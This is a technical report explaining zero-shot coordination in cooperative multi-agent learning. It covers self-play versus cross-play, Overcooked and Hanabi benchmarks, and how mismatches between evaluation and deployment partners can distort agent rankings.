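# Zero-shot coordination as out-of-distribution generalisation: training partners, deployment partners and the evaluation of cooperative agents

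## Cooperative agents and partners they have not met

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that works well with partners it has never met, without further training once it meets them. In machine learning, "zero-shot" means handling a new case without prior examples of it. The problem arises in cooperative multi-agent learning, where several programs learn to do a task together and share the reward. These programs usually practise with one another or with copies of themselves, and become closely adapted to those partners. An agent trained this way may work perfectly with its training partners but be useless with the different ones it meets in deployment. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which have to deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic every day. *JaxAHT* (2026),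 which presents a software library for this research, gives the examples of a warehouse with robots from several manufacturers and an assistant working with people it has never met.

### A task with one shared reward

A cooperative task for two players can be modelled in time steps. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, such as the positions of two cooks and the contents of their pots. Each player chooses an action, and the state then changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions. Both players receive the same reward, rₜ, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

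A policy, written π, is a player's complete rule of behaviour: for anything the player may have seen so far, it gives the probability of each action. Two policies together have an expected return,

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

which is the reward summed over a whole game and averaged over the chance events in it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The notation is close to that of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

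In many tasks, a player sees only part of the state. Its policy then has to rely on the history of its own observations and actions, and the partner's behaviour becomes evidence about what the player cannot see. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars and infers from them that there is a pedestrian out of sight. A shared-reward task of this kind is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

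Agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning. They play many games, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher reward. An agent needs a partner to train with, and the most convenient one is a copy of itself. In self-play, one training process controls both players and looks for the policy π that earns the most reward when paired with itself, that is, the π with the highest J(π, π). Where the players have different roles, the process trains a matched pair of policies instead, which is also called self-play.

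Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. These agents also play well against unfamiliar opponents, because when one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human plays badly. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes the human will choose the best branch, but gets only 1 when the human chooses another.

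### Why separate runs fail together

Cooperation can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. *Convention for One* (2026) restates the simplest example, a matching game from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book on convention. Two players each choose A or B without consulting each other. Each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

Let a self-play learner choose A with probability p. Playing with a copy of itself, it matches with probability

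J = p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 1 at p = 0 and at p = 1, and only ½ at p = ½. The slope of this curve is 4p − 2. A learner that starts slightly above one half therefore climbs towards always choosing A, and a learner that starts slightly below goes to B. The starting point comes from the random numbers of that training run (its "seed"), and nothing in the game favours either end. Every finished learner scores a perfect 1 with its own copy. An A-player and a B-player together score 0, every time.

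Suppose that four separate runs take place and the third happens to land on B. Pairing each policy with each gives these scores:

| | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (A) | Run 3 (B) | Run 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 2 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 3 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers call such a table a cross-play matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The other twelve cells hold the cross-play scores of policies from separate runs, and these average ½. The difference between the two averages, here ½, is the SP-XP gap. In games where the seats differ, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) also averages cross-play scores over the seating, so that the result does not depend on which policy trained in which role.

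All four runs found an optimal policy, but the self-play objective has two maxima and gives no reason to prefer either. More levers make a match less likely. In the ten-lever version that Hu and colleagues use, two separate learners match one time in ten. Hu and colleagues then change the payoff of a single lever from 1.0 to 0.9. Self-play agents still choose one of the other nine, which have the higher payoff. Two strangers who choose at random among those nine can expect only 0.11, whereas two who both choose the odd lever, the only one they can single out, get 0.9. Over 30 seeds, the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed entirely when paired with one another. The best policy in self-play can thus differ from the best policy with a stranger, and further self-play does not bring agents closer to the latter.

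Always-A and always-B are conventions, which in Lewis's tradition are regularities of behaviour that solve a coordination problem and have alternatives that would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the stock example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) and elsewhere. People following a convention can act differently from one another, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. A convention can also fix the meaning of a signal. In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and must choose the act that suits the state. Two codes work perfectly, but if the sender uses one and the receiver uses the other, the receiver chooses the wrong act every time, which is worse than guessing.

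The same thing happens in larger learning problems. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), self-play converged to several incompatible conventions in a traffic game, in a game of navigation and communication, and in a Stag Hunt, where players must take a risk to reach a joint goal. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use "convention" more broadly for any group of mutually compatible policies, and stress that some conventions may yield much higher rewards than others. This report uses the word only for equally good ways to coordinate.

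If the partner's policy π′ is known, the thing to aim at is the best response to it, the policy that earns most with that partner:

BR(π′) = argmax over π of J(π, π′).

In the matching game, the best response to a partner who always plays A is to play A. That is also the best response to a partner who plays A six times in ten, but it earns only 0.6, so the partner's own play limits what any agent can achieve with it. When the partner is unknown, the ego agent (the agent under test) can at most respond well to a range of possible partners. If half of them always play A and half always play B, no policy averages more than ½ in a single game. Over ten rounds with the same partner, the ego agent can copy its partner's previous choice from the second round on and expect 9½ points out of 10. This depends on the partner not changing its choice. If two agents both copy and start with a mismatch,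 they swap options every round and never score. Sriraman and colleagues make a related objection to the usual way of training adaptive agents. Because every training partner sticks to one convention, the agent learns to follow but never learns that it could sometimes lead.

### Overcooked

Much of the experimental work uses two games. The first is Carroll and colleagues' simplified grid version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks in awkward kitchens. Each of two cooks can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, leave them for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both players a reward of 20. In the original experiments, a game lasted 400 steps.

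Five kitchen layouts became standard, and *JaxAHT* still includes all of them. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report the scores below in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents per layout by ordinary self-play and then paired them with one another.

| Layout | The difficulty | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | A small shared space in which the cooks easily collide | 259 | 257 |
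| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for some of the jobs | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get round a ring between two corners without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | It pays to pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

Each soup earns 20 points, so the Counter Circuit scores amount to about eight soups for a pair that trained together and about three for a pair that did not. The gap is close to zero in the first two kitchens, so a layout does not test coordination with strangers just because it has two cooks. The gaps in the other three may come from conflicting conventions, but a stranger's different route or timing can also lead an agent into situations it never saw in training. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen in the original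 game, so they have little need to interpret each other's actions. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a successor, OvercookedV2, in which cooks have a limited view and may have to learn from a partner which recipe to cook.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom can see everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

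On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in another player's hand and uses one of eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card is added to its stack if it comes next in order; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but in much research it keeps the points for cards already played. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, especially for badly matched partners, who often lose all three lives.

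Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players, even beginners in their first game, make up for the shortage by inferring more from a hint than its literal content. For example, a player who learns only that one card is red may conclude that the card is playable, since a teammate would otherwise have had little reason to mention it.

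Self-play agents develop codes that have no such rationale. One of Bard and colleagues' agents used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Hu and colleagues describe a pair in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second". Such a pair is playing Lewis's signalling game with mismatched codes, and each misreading can lose them a life.

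In two-player games, the agents that Bard and colleagues trained scored 20 or more in self-play, yet some scored essentially zero with any other agent. For a leading method of the time, Hu and colleagues found an average score of 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Cross-play scores depend a good deal on what varies between training runs, however, and their twelve agents differed in neural network design as well as in seed. A published self-play agent, which Hu and colleagues selected for its good cross-play, scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed.

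Those are results from 2019 and 2020. In the figures Chirra and colleagues give for November 2026, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm scores 24.53 in two-player Hanabi self-play and 15.63 in cross-play between seeds, while the strongest methods score about 24 in both. Two-player Hanabi is therefore close to solved when the partners come from different runs of the same algorithm. On OvercookedV2, where older methods did badly, coding agents now have the best cross-play scores. These agents are large language models that write a policy as a computer program, test it in self-play and revise it.

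### Two names for the problem

The older name for this problem is ad hoc teamwork. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a challenge to their field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, and introduced it with the example of a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. The bystanders who run to help do not know one another, do not all speak the same language, and cannot tell who has a telephone or knows first aid, but they must divide up the work at once. Another example is a pick-up soccer game, in which a good player soon finds a useful role among strangers.

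They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. The tester assembles a pool of competent teammates, picks from it a team that can do the task, replaces one random member with each candidate in turn, and records the scores. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate, though only for that task and that pool. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the problem to three assumptions: the agents could not coordinate beforehand, the learner cannot control how its teammates work, and all the agents share an objective.

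Hu and colleagues introduced the name "zero-shot coordination" ten years after the challenge. They imagine several designers who will each build an agent for cooperative games that nobody can specify in advance, and who cannot consult about the strategies their agents will use. They ask which learning procedure all the designers should adopt. This problem differs in two ways from ad hoc teamwork as they describe it. First, ad hoc teamwork usually leaves the agent time to learn about its teammates during play, whereas in the pure zero-shot case the policy is fixed before the partners meet. Second, the partner's designer was also preparing it for strangers, whereas a teammate in ad hoc teamwork may be arbitrary.

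The second restriction did not hold for long. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the original set-up captured what it was meant to, and researchers still disagree about which partners an agent should be tested with. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive identical rewards. Wang and colleagues define it in terms of deployment partners, the partners the ego agent will meet in use, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest average J over them.

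## How a change of partner differs from ordinary generalisation

Developers rarely have access to an agent's deployment partners while building it, so they train and then test it with other partners. The training, test and deployment partners therefore all matter, and these three groups can differ a great deal.

The training algorithm supplies the training partners. In self-play these are copies of the ego agent, and in many other methods they are a population of agents the algorithm produced beforehand. The experimenter chooses the evaluation partners, which may be people, models of people, hand-written programs or agents from other training runs. The deployment partners depend on the agent's purpose. Wang and colleagues give care robots and team sports as examples. A care robot has to work with its patients whether or not they resemble its training partners.

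One can describe each collection by a probability distribution p, where p(π′) is the chance that the next partner has the policy π′. The ego agent's expected score is then

J_p(π) = Σ p(π′) J(π, π′),

with the sum running over all partners. Training raises this score under p_train, a published result reports it under p_eval, and users experience it under p_dep.

Changing the procedure that generates an agent's partners can be enough to lower its score. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained by two common methods did worse after such a change: population-based training, in which a group of agents learn together, and fictitious co-play, in which the ego agent learns with saved self-play agents. Agents that had trained with partners subject to human-like limits of perception and movement did not score lower. All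 these partners were programs, and a study of whether the agents rank in the same order with people is still to come.

### The partners are part of the solution

Wang and colleagues write the goal of zero-shot coordination as an optimisation problem. For two players it is

max over Π_train and O of E[ J( O(Π_train), π′ ) ], with π′ picked uniformly from Π_test.

Here Π_train is the population of training partners, O is the procedure that turns this population into an ego policy, and Π_test is the set of deployment partners. A typical O looks for the best common response, the policy with the highest average score over the training population:

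O(Π_train) = argmax over π of E[ J(π, π′) ], with π′ picked uniformly from Π_train.

With more than two players, the average covers partner groups of every possible size, and copies of the ego agent fill the remaining places.

The maximisation runs over Π_train as well as O, so choosing the partners is part of the task. In ten rounds of the matching game, if Π_train contains only A-players, any policy that keeps playing A with them earns all 10 points, and training does not determine what the agent would do after seeing a B. If half the population plays B, the best common response is again to copy the partner from the second round on. No improvement to O will reliably produce this copying policy from a population of A-players, because that population contains no evidence that B-players exist.

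A developer who knew Π_test could train with it, but in practice the developer has to guess. The uniform average is also a simplification, since a deployed agent will meet some kinds of partner more often than others.

### New photographs, new mailboxes and new levels

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals they show. Researchers usually assume that the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or IID), so the test photographs are new but of the same kind as the training photographs. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, set out several guarantees for this case. For models of limited complexity, the possible gap between the training score and the score on new examples shrinks towards zero as the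 number of training examples grows.

The same reasoning applies to partners if they too come from one distribution. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) derives a bound of this kind for a robot that has learned alongside N partners, and compares it with the robot's performance in simulation with 1,000 partners from the same distribution. The bound covers new partners only if they come from that distribution. A partner can thus be new to an agent without being out of distribution.

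Covariate shift is a widely studied departure from the IID case. The inputs change in frequency, but the right answer for each stays the same. Redko and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on someone's office mailbox and then used to sort the same person's private mail. Personal messages were rare in the office mailbox, so the filter may mark many of them as spam.

Partners fit this definition if one treats the whole policy π′ as the input. The score J(π, π′) is the same in testing and deployment, and only how often the ego agent meets π′ differs. But the ego agent never sees the whole policy, only, at most, the actions it produces in the current game.

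Reinforcement learning has a closer parallel in agents that face new environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a "context" to specify each environment in a collection. The context, such as the random seed that generates a video game level, stays fixed during an episode. An agent trains on one set of contexts and then faces another set without further training. In Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, agents train on 200 levels and then play the full range. The 200 levels are a random sample of that range, so this is an IID problem. A robot that trains in simulation and then works in the real world faces an out-of-distribution problem.

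Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the return over the training contexts minus the return over the test contexts. The SP-XP gap has the same form, with copies as the training contexts and strangers as the test contexts. Both gaps have the same weakness, since an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues leave cooperation with new team-mates out of their survey, but remark that it would be mathematically equivalent to the problem they study if one modelled the team-mates as part of the environment's dynamics.

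### What changes when the context is a partner

The clearest difference is where the training data come from. Two teams can train different image classifiers on the same photographs, but in zero-shot coordination a change of algorithm usually changes the training partners and therefore the data. In E3T, an extreme case that *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes, the training partners are mixtures of the ego agent's own policy and a random one, so they change whenever the ego agent does. Kirk and colleagues allow for learners that control their training contexts, but these learners can only choose how often to use each context in a fixed set, whereas an algorithm for zero-shot coordination often creates the partners it trains with.

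Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, observe that researchers typically train the ego agent as if they could not control the set of team-mates, although the make-up of that set strongly influences generalisation. Their own algorithm alternates between improving the ego agent and generating team-mates that expose its weaknesses. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, took the opposite approach and held the partners constant to study the learner. They gave all the methods they trained the same ready-made population, like a shared dataset, so that none could gain an advantage by building a better one.

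A partner also changes what the ego agent's own actions do. Suppose the ego agent takes action a in state s while its partner, who observes o′, takes action a′. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, average over the partner's choices to get the dynamics that the ego agent in effect faces:

P_π′(s′ | s, a) = Σ over a′ of P(s′ | s, a, a′) π′(a′ | o′).

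The first factor, P(s′ | s, a, a′), is set by the game and is the same for every partner. The second is the partner's policy. For example, the ego agent and its partner are cooks on either side of an empty square that only one of them can enter, and neither moves if both try. If the partner tries to enter the square one time in ten, the ego agent's step succeeds with probability 0.9. If the partner tries eight times in ten, the same step succeeds with probability 0.2. The partner's policy affects the reward for an action in the same way, as in the matching game.

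Jing and colleagues keep the partner's policy fixed throughout the interaction, but a fixed policy can still have a memory. In Villin and colleagues' version of the formula, the partner's action depends on its whole history of observations and actions, so the ego agent faces an environment whose hidden state is the partner's memory.

Partners react to each other, so the states that arise in a game depend on both policies, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. The probability of a given course of play in a two-player game is the product, over all steps, of the probabilities of the ego agent's action, the partner's action and the resulting change in the world. Replacing the partner alters the second factor at every step, and the effects build up over the game. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot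 Coordination*, trace coordination failure to this change. Self-play optimises the return over the games that two co-adapted policies produce, and a new partner produces a different distribution of games, perhaps with unfamiliar states.

### A ranking that reverses

A small calculation shows what a mismatch can do to a test. Take ten rounds of the matching game, with every round counting equally, and partners who either always play A or always play B. Agent X always plays A, so it scores 10 with an A-partner and 0 with a B-partner. Agent Y passes in the first round to see what its partner does, which costs it the point, and then copies. It scores 9 with either partner. (If watching were free, Y could open with A and never do worse than X. The lost point stands for whatever an agent gives up in order to learn about its partner.)

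If a share q of the partners play A, X scores 10q on average and Y scores 9. X therefore scores higher than Y only if more than 90% of the partners play A.

| Share of A-partners | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | 9 |

An experimenter whose test partners are 95% A-players will report that X is better by half a point. If deployment partners are evenly split, Y is better by four points. The experimenter measured correctly, and a larger test with the same mix of partners would only make the wrong ranking for deployment look more certain.

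Villin and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a purely cooperative game. They trained one agent for the best average score over nine partners, such as one that always defects and one that returns its opponent's last move, and another for the best worst-case score. With the training partners, the first agent averaged 8.54 and the second 7.69. They then sampled 512 new partners that behaved similarly to the original nine, and with these the first agent averaged 8.07 and the second 8.34.

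Their cooking experiments gave a less clear-cut result. An agent trained with a fixed population scored 210 with that population, while an agent trained with its own earlier versions scored 130 with the same partners. The first agent had already practised with these partners. With a second population, built in the same way from a different seed, the two agents scored 151 and 152 respectively. The 80-point lead had disappeared, though each average comes from only three training runs and has a standard error between 14 and 24 points.

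Rankings can also reverse when the kind of evaluation partner changes. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods in the Counter Circuit kitchen of Overcooked. The methods that came first and fourth with people swapped places when the partners were self-play agents.

The partners in the X and Y example are easy to deal with because they never react. Suppose instead that a partner plays A until the first round without a match, then B. With X it plays A ten times, as an ordinary A-partner would, and X scores 10. Y passes in round one, so the partner switches to B. In round two Y copies the A it saw in round one and misses again, then matches from round three on and scores 8. Nobody could have predicted this from recordings of X's games. Because the partner's moves depend on the agent it plays with, an experimenter cannot record them once and use them to score every later agent, as one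 can with a set of labelled photographs.

### How wrong a score can be

The possible error has a simple limit. It uses the total variation distance between the evaluation and deployment partners,

TV = ½ Σ | p_eval(π′) − p_dep(π′) |,

which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of partners. (Redko and colleagues use a definition twice as large.) Let R be the agent's highest return with any of these partners minus its lowest. Then

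| J_eval(π) − J_dep(π) | ≤ R × TV.

This is because one distribution can be turned into the other by moving a total probability of TV between partners. In the worst case, all of it moves from the partner with whom the agent does best to the partner with whom it does worst, and each unit moved lowers the expected return by R.

In the example, the share of A-partners falls from 0.95 to 0.50, so TV is 0.45. The range for X is 10, so the bound is 10 × 0.45 = 4.5. X's score falls by exactly this amount, from 9.5 to 5, so no smaller bound would be correct without further assumptions. Y scores the same with everyone, so its range and its bound are both 0. Someone who knew only that scores in this game lie between 0 and 10 would have to allow for an error of up to 4.5 for Y as well.

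The same argument applies to the difference between two agents. X leads Y by 1 point with A-partners and trails by 9 with B-partners, so the difference has a range of 10 points. Given its reported lead of 0.5, X is therefore sure to stay ahead only while TV is below 0.05, which here means that A-partners make up more than 90% of partners.

Domain adaptation theory, which studies models trained in one setting and used in another, has an older bound of this form for classifiers. Redko and colleagues trace it to work by Ben-David and others in 2007. Under this bound, the error in the new setting is at most the sum of the error in the old one, the distance between the two input distributions, and a term for how much the right answers differ between the settings. That third term drops out here because J(π, π′) does not depend on where π′ came from.

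The distance is hard to use in practice. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) notes that one cannot estimate it from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Counting partners of each type is enough when there are two known types, but there is no agreed list of types for real people or neural networks.

### Test partners with nothing in common with the real ones

Suppose the experimenter tests only with A-partners and the agent meets only B-partners in deployment. TV is then 1, its maximum, and the bound equals the whole range of possible scores. A test score of 10 is consistent with any deployment score from 0 to 10, so the bound adds nothing to what was known before the test. In deployment, X will drop from 10 to 0 while Y stays at 9, but this can't be predicted from their test scores of 10 and 9.

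Statisticians often correct for a mismatch by reweighting each test result in proportion to p_dep(π′) / p_eval(π′), so that partners who were too rare in the test count for more. This works in the first version of the example. To get from 95% A-partners to 50%, each result with an A-partner gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each result with a B-partner gets a weight of 0.50/0.05, or 10. This gives the correct averages, 5 for X and 9 for Y.

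The correction depends heavily on the few B-partners in the test. A random sample of 20 test partners contains one B-partner on average and has a 36% chance of containing none. *Mandoline* (2021) demonstrates the problem in an artificial experiment with 10,000 points from each of two distributions. When very few points from the first distribution resembled those from the second, a standard reweighting method gave those few points enormous weights, and its estimate was worse than one with no correction.

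If the test includes no B-partners, their weight is 0.50 divided by 0, and there are no results to apply it to. Reweighting changes how much existing observations count, so it cannot replace missing ones. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of medical data that include no women, which no weighting of the men's records can correct.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, use an example to show why more data of the same kind would not help either. A program has to learn whether a point lies in the upper half of a square, but all its training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters. "Upper" and "left" always go together there, so a program that has learned "left" makes no mistakes in training but is wrong on every point in the other two quarters. The training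 data fit both rules equally well, just as games with A-partners fit both always playing A and opening with A and then copying.

Strictly speaking, evaluation and deployment partners hardly ever overlap. Two neural networks from separate training runs will almost never give exactly the same probabilities to every action, so they are different policies, and the TV between two such sets is 1. Yet agents can score about the same with both sets. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents from different seeds of one program can stand in for agents from independently written programs. They used Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, which keeps agents from settling on one of several symmetrical options. They made 22 versions of the program by varying its details, trained eight agents with each, and discarded 11 versions whose agents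 played poorly even in self-play. Average cross-play was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This result comes from one method in one game, with competent partners and program variations devised by a single team.

To explain such agreement one has to assume that similar partners lead to similar scores. Villin and colleagues do this formally. They measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in each state and taking the largest total. If every deployment partner is within ε of some test partner, then the ego agent's score with it differs from its score with that test partner by less than

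ε × T² × ρ / 2,

where T is the number of steps and ρ the largest reward in a single step. This holds even if the two sets have no partner in common.

The guarantee is weak, however. The distance between a partner who always plays A and one who plays A 95% of the time is 0.1. For that distance, the formula allows X's scores with the two partners to differ by about 5 points over ten rounds, but they differ by only half a point. In Overcooked, with 400 steps and 20 points for a soup, guaranteeing a score to within one soup would require every deployment partner's action probabilities to match a test partner's to about one part in 80,000. Even then, the guarantee applies to individual partners. Villin and colleagues point out that the average score over deployment partners can still be as low as the worst test score, because all the deployment partners may resemble the worst test partner.

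### Whether partners are a special case

Wang and colleagues call zero-shot coordination a "unique" out-of-distribution challenge, but much of the challenge is shared with ordinary generalisation. Every deployed model receives data unlike its training data, and a new partner can be seen as one more such change. Once the partner's policy is part of the environment, a new partner is a new environment, as Kirk and colleagues allow and Villin and colleagues assume. The total variation bound and the limits of reweighting are also general results, not specific to partners.

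Some experiments also suggest that generalising to new partners is not wholly separate from generalising to new environments, because variety in the environment may partly substitute for variety in partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner across a huge variety of generated environments, and the agents became better at cooperating with new partners, including people. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create virtual versions of a game by blocking some of its states, which exposes the ego agent to a wider range of imperfect partners.

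Jing and colleagues tested models that adapt by reading a record of their own past interactions, a technique that had worked in single-agent tasks. The models trained with partners produced by reinforcement learning and were then tested with hand-written ones. They often scored below agents that acted at random, and they did not improve with longer interaction. They did just as badly in unfamiliar kitchens, so the new partners cannot be the whole explanation, and the results do not clearly favour treating a change of partner as a special case.

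A change of partner differs from ordinary generalisation most clearly in where the mismatch comes from. A spam filter fails in a new mailbox because the mail is different, and its maker can often collect some of the new mail and train on it. A self-play agent may face unfamiliar partners as soon as it is deployed, even if nothing in the world has changed, because its own training algorithm produced the partners it trained with. Two algorithms for the same task can therefore face shifts of different sizes, and a comparison between them partly measures how closely each one's training partners resembled the deployment partners.

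Learners in other fields also generate some of their own training data, so the problem is not unique to coordination. Whether a change of partner is out of distribution depends on which partners the designer expects the agent to meet. If those partners come from the same process as the training partners, meeting a new one is ordinary IID generalisation.

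## Partners from the same algorithm or partners from anywhere

Researchers define an unfamiliar partner in two ways. The narrower definition covers only partners from separate runs of the algorithm that produced the ego agent. The broader one also allows partners from other algorithms or any other source.

The choice of partners can change which policy is best. In the ten-lever game, one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the others give 1.0. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent preparing for self-play partners should pick at random among the nine 1.0 levers, since each such partner has settled on one of them. Partners that have prepared for strangers will choose the 0.9 lever, so an agent preparing for them should choose it too. Either policy scores zero with the other kind of partner.

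### The same-algorithm test and Other-Play

In the original set-up of Hu and colleagues, several designers run the same learning algorithm separately. The score of an algorithm L is then its average cross-play,

XP(L) = E[ J(π, π′) ], with π and π′ from separate runs of L.

The algorithm L produces both the ego agent and the evaluation partners, so changing the algorithm also changes the test. Without further assumptions, an algorithm that always outputs the policy "choose the third lever" would get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues exclude such solutions by assuming that the designers share no names for actions or observations and know only the structure of the game, for example that one lever gives a smaller reward than the rest.

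Their own algorithm, Other-Play, relies on the symmetries of the game. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In a square room with a goal at its centre, exchanging left and right is a symmetry. Where self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), Other-Play maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ picked uniformly from the known symmetries.

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling can swap any 1.0 lever with any other 1.0 lever, so an agent that favours one of them matches its relabelled partner one time in nine. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so an agent trained with Other-Play chooses it.

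In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. Before each training game, the program randomly relabels the colours separately for each agent. If one agent starts using red hints to mean "play your second card", its partner sees those hints in a different colour from game to game, so the two never learn the code.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the self-play method that had done so badly in cross-play. They also tried training the agent to predict whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard. Each combination again has 12 agents, varying in network design and seed.

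| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + extra task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points with almost no loss in self-play. The extra task does not use symmetries, but on its own it raised cross-play scores slightly more. Recolouring also cannot remove a convention that ignores which colour a hint names. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group.

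### Ties that relabelling cannot break

Treutlein and colleagues formalised the "no shared names" assumption as the label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same task under a random relabelling, trains a full team on it with a learning algorithm, and keeps one member. These agents' policies are then translated back to the original labels and scored together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

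Other-Play does not always solve this problem. In a counterexample from Treutlein and colleagues, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's choice after the first round. Without labels, they can only choose at random in round one, which earns 0 points on average. If they match, they can both repeat their choice in round two or both switch, and either plan earns 1 point. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Either plan is therefore worth ½ × 1 = ½ on average.

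When a repeater meets a switcher, every match in round one leads to a mismatch in round two, so the pair's expected return is −½. Other-Play gives both plans the same value and learned both in the experiments. If half the runs learn each plan, the expected return for two agents from separate runs is 0 instead of ½. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this one, rather than imperfect training, may explain the gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play for plain Other-Play in Hanabi.

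They also found a remedy, in which each designer trains several policies (up to 32 in the experiments) and keeps the one with the highest value under a fixed formula. The formula was a neural network with random weights, identical for all designers. This brought cross-play scores close to the optimum, and they proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem.

They took this success as evidence of a flaw in how the problem was defined, because a shared random formula is a convention agreed in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They proposed that designers should be free to share high-level ideas for an algorithm but no code, parameters or seeds, and conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Wolski and colleagues tried to test this version with their Other-Play variants. They excluded pairings between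 different algorithms because their definition lets the designers agree on the algorithm.

### Off-Belief Learning

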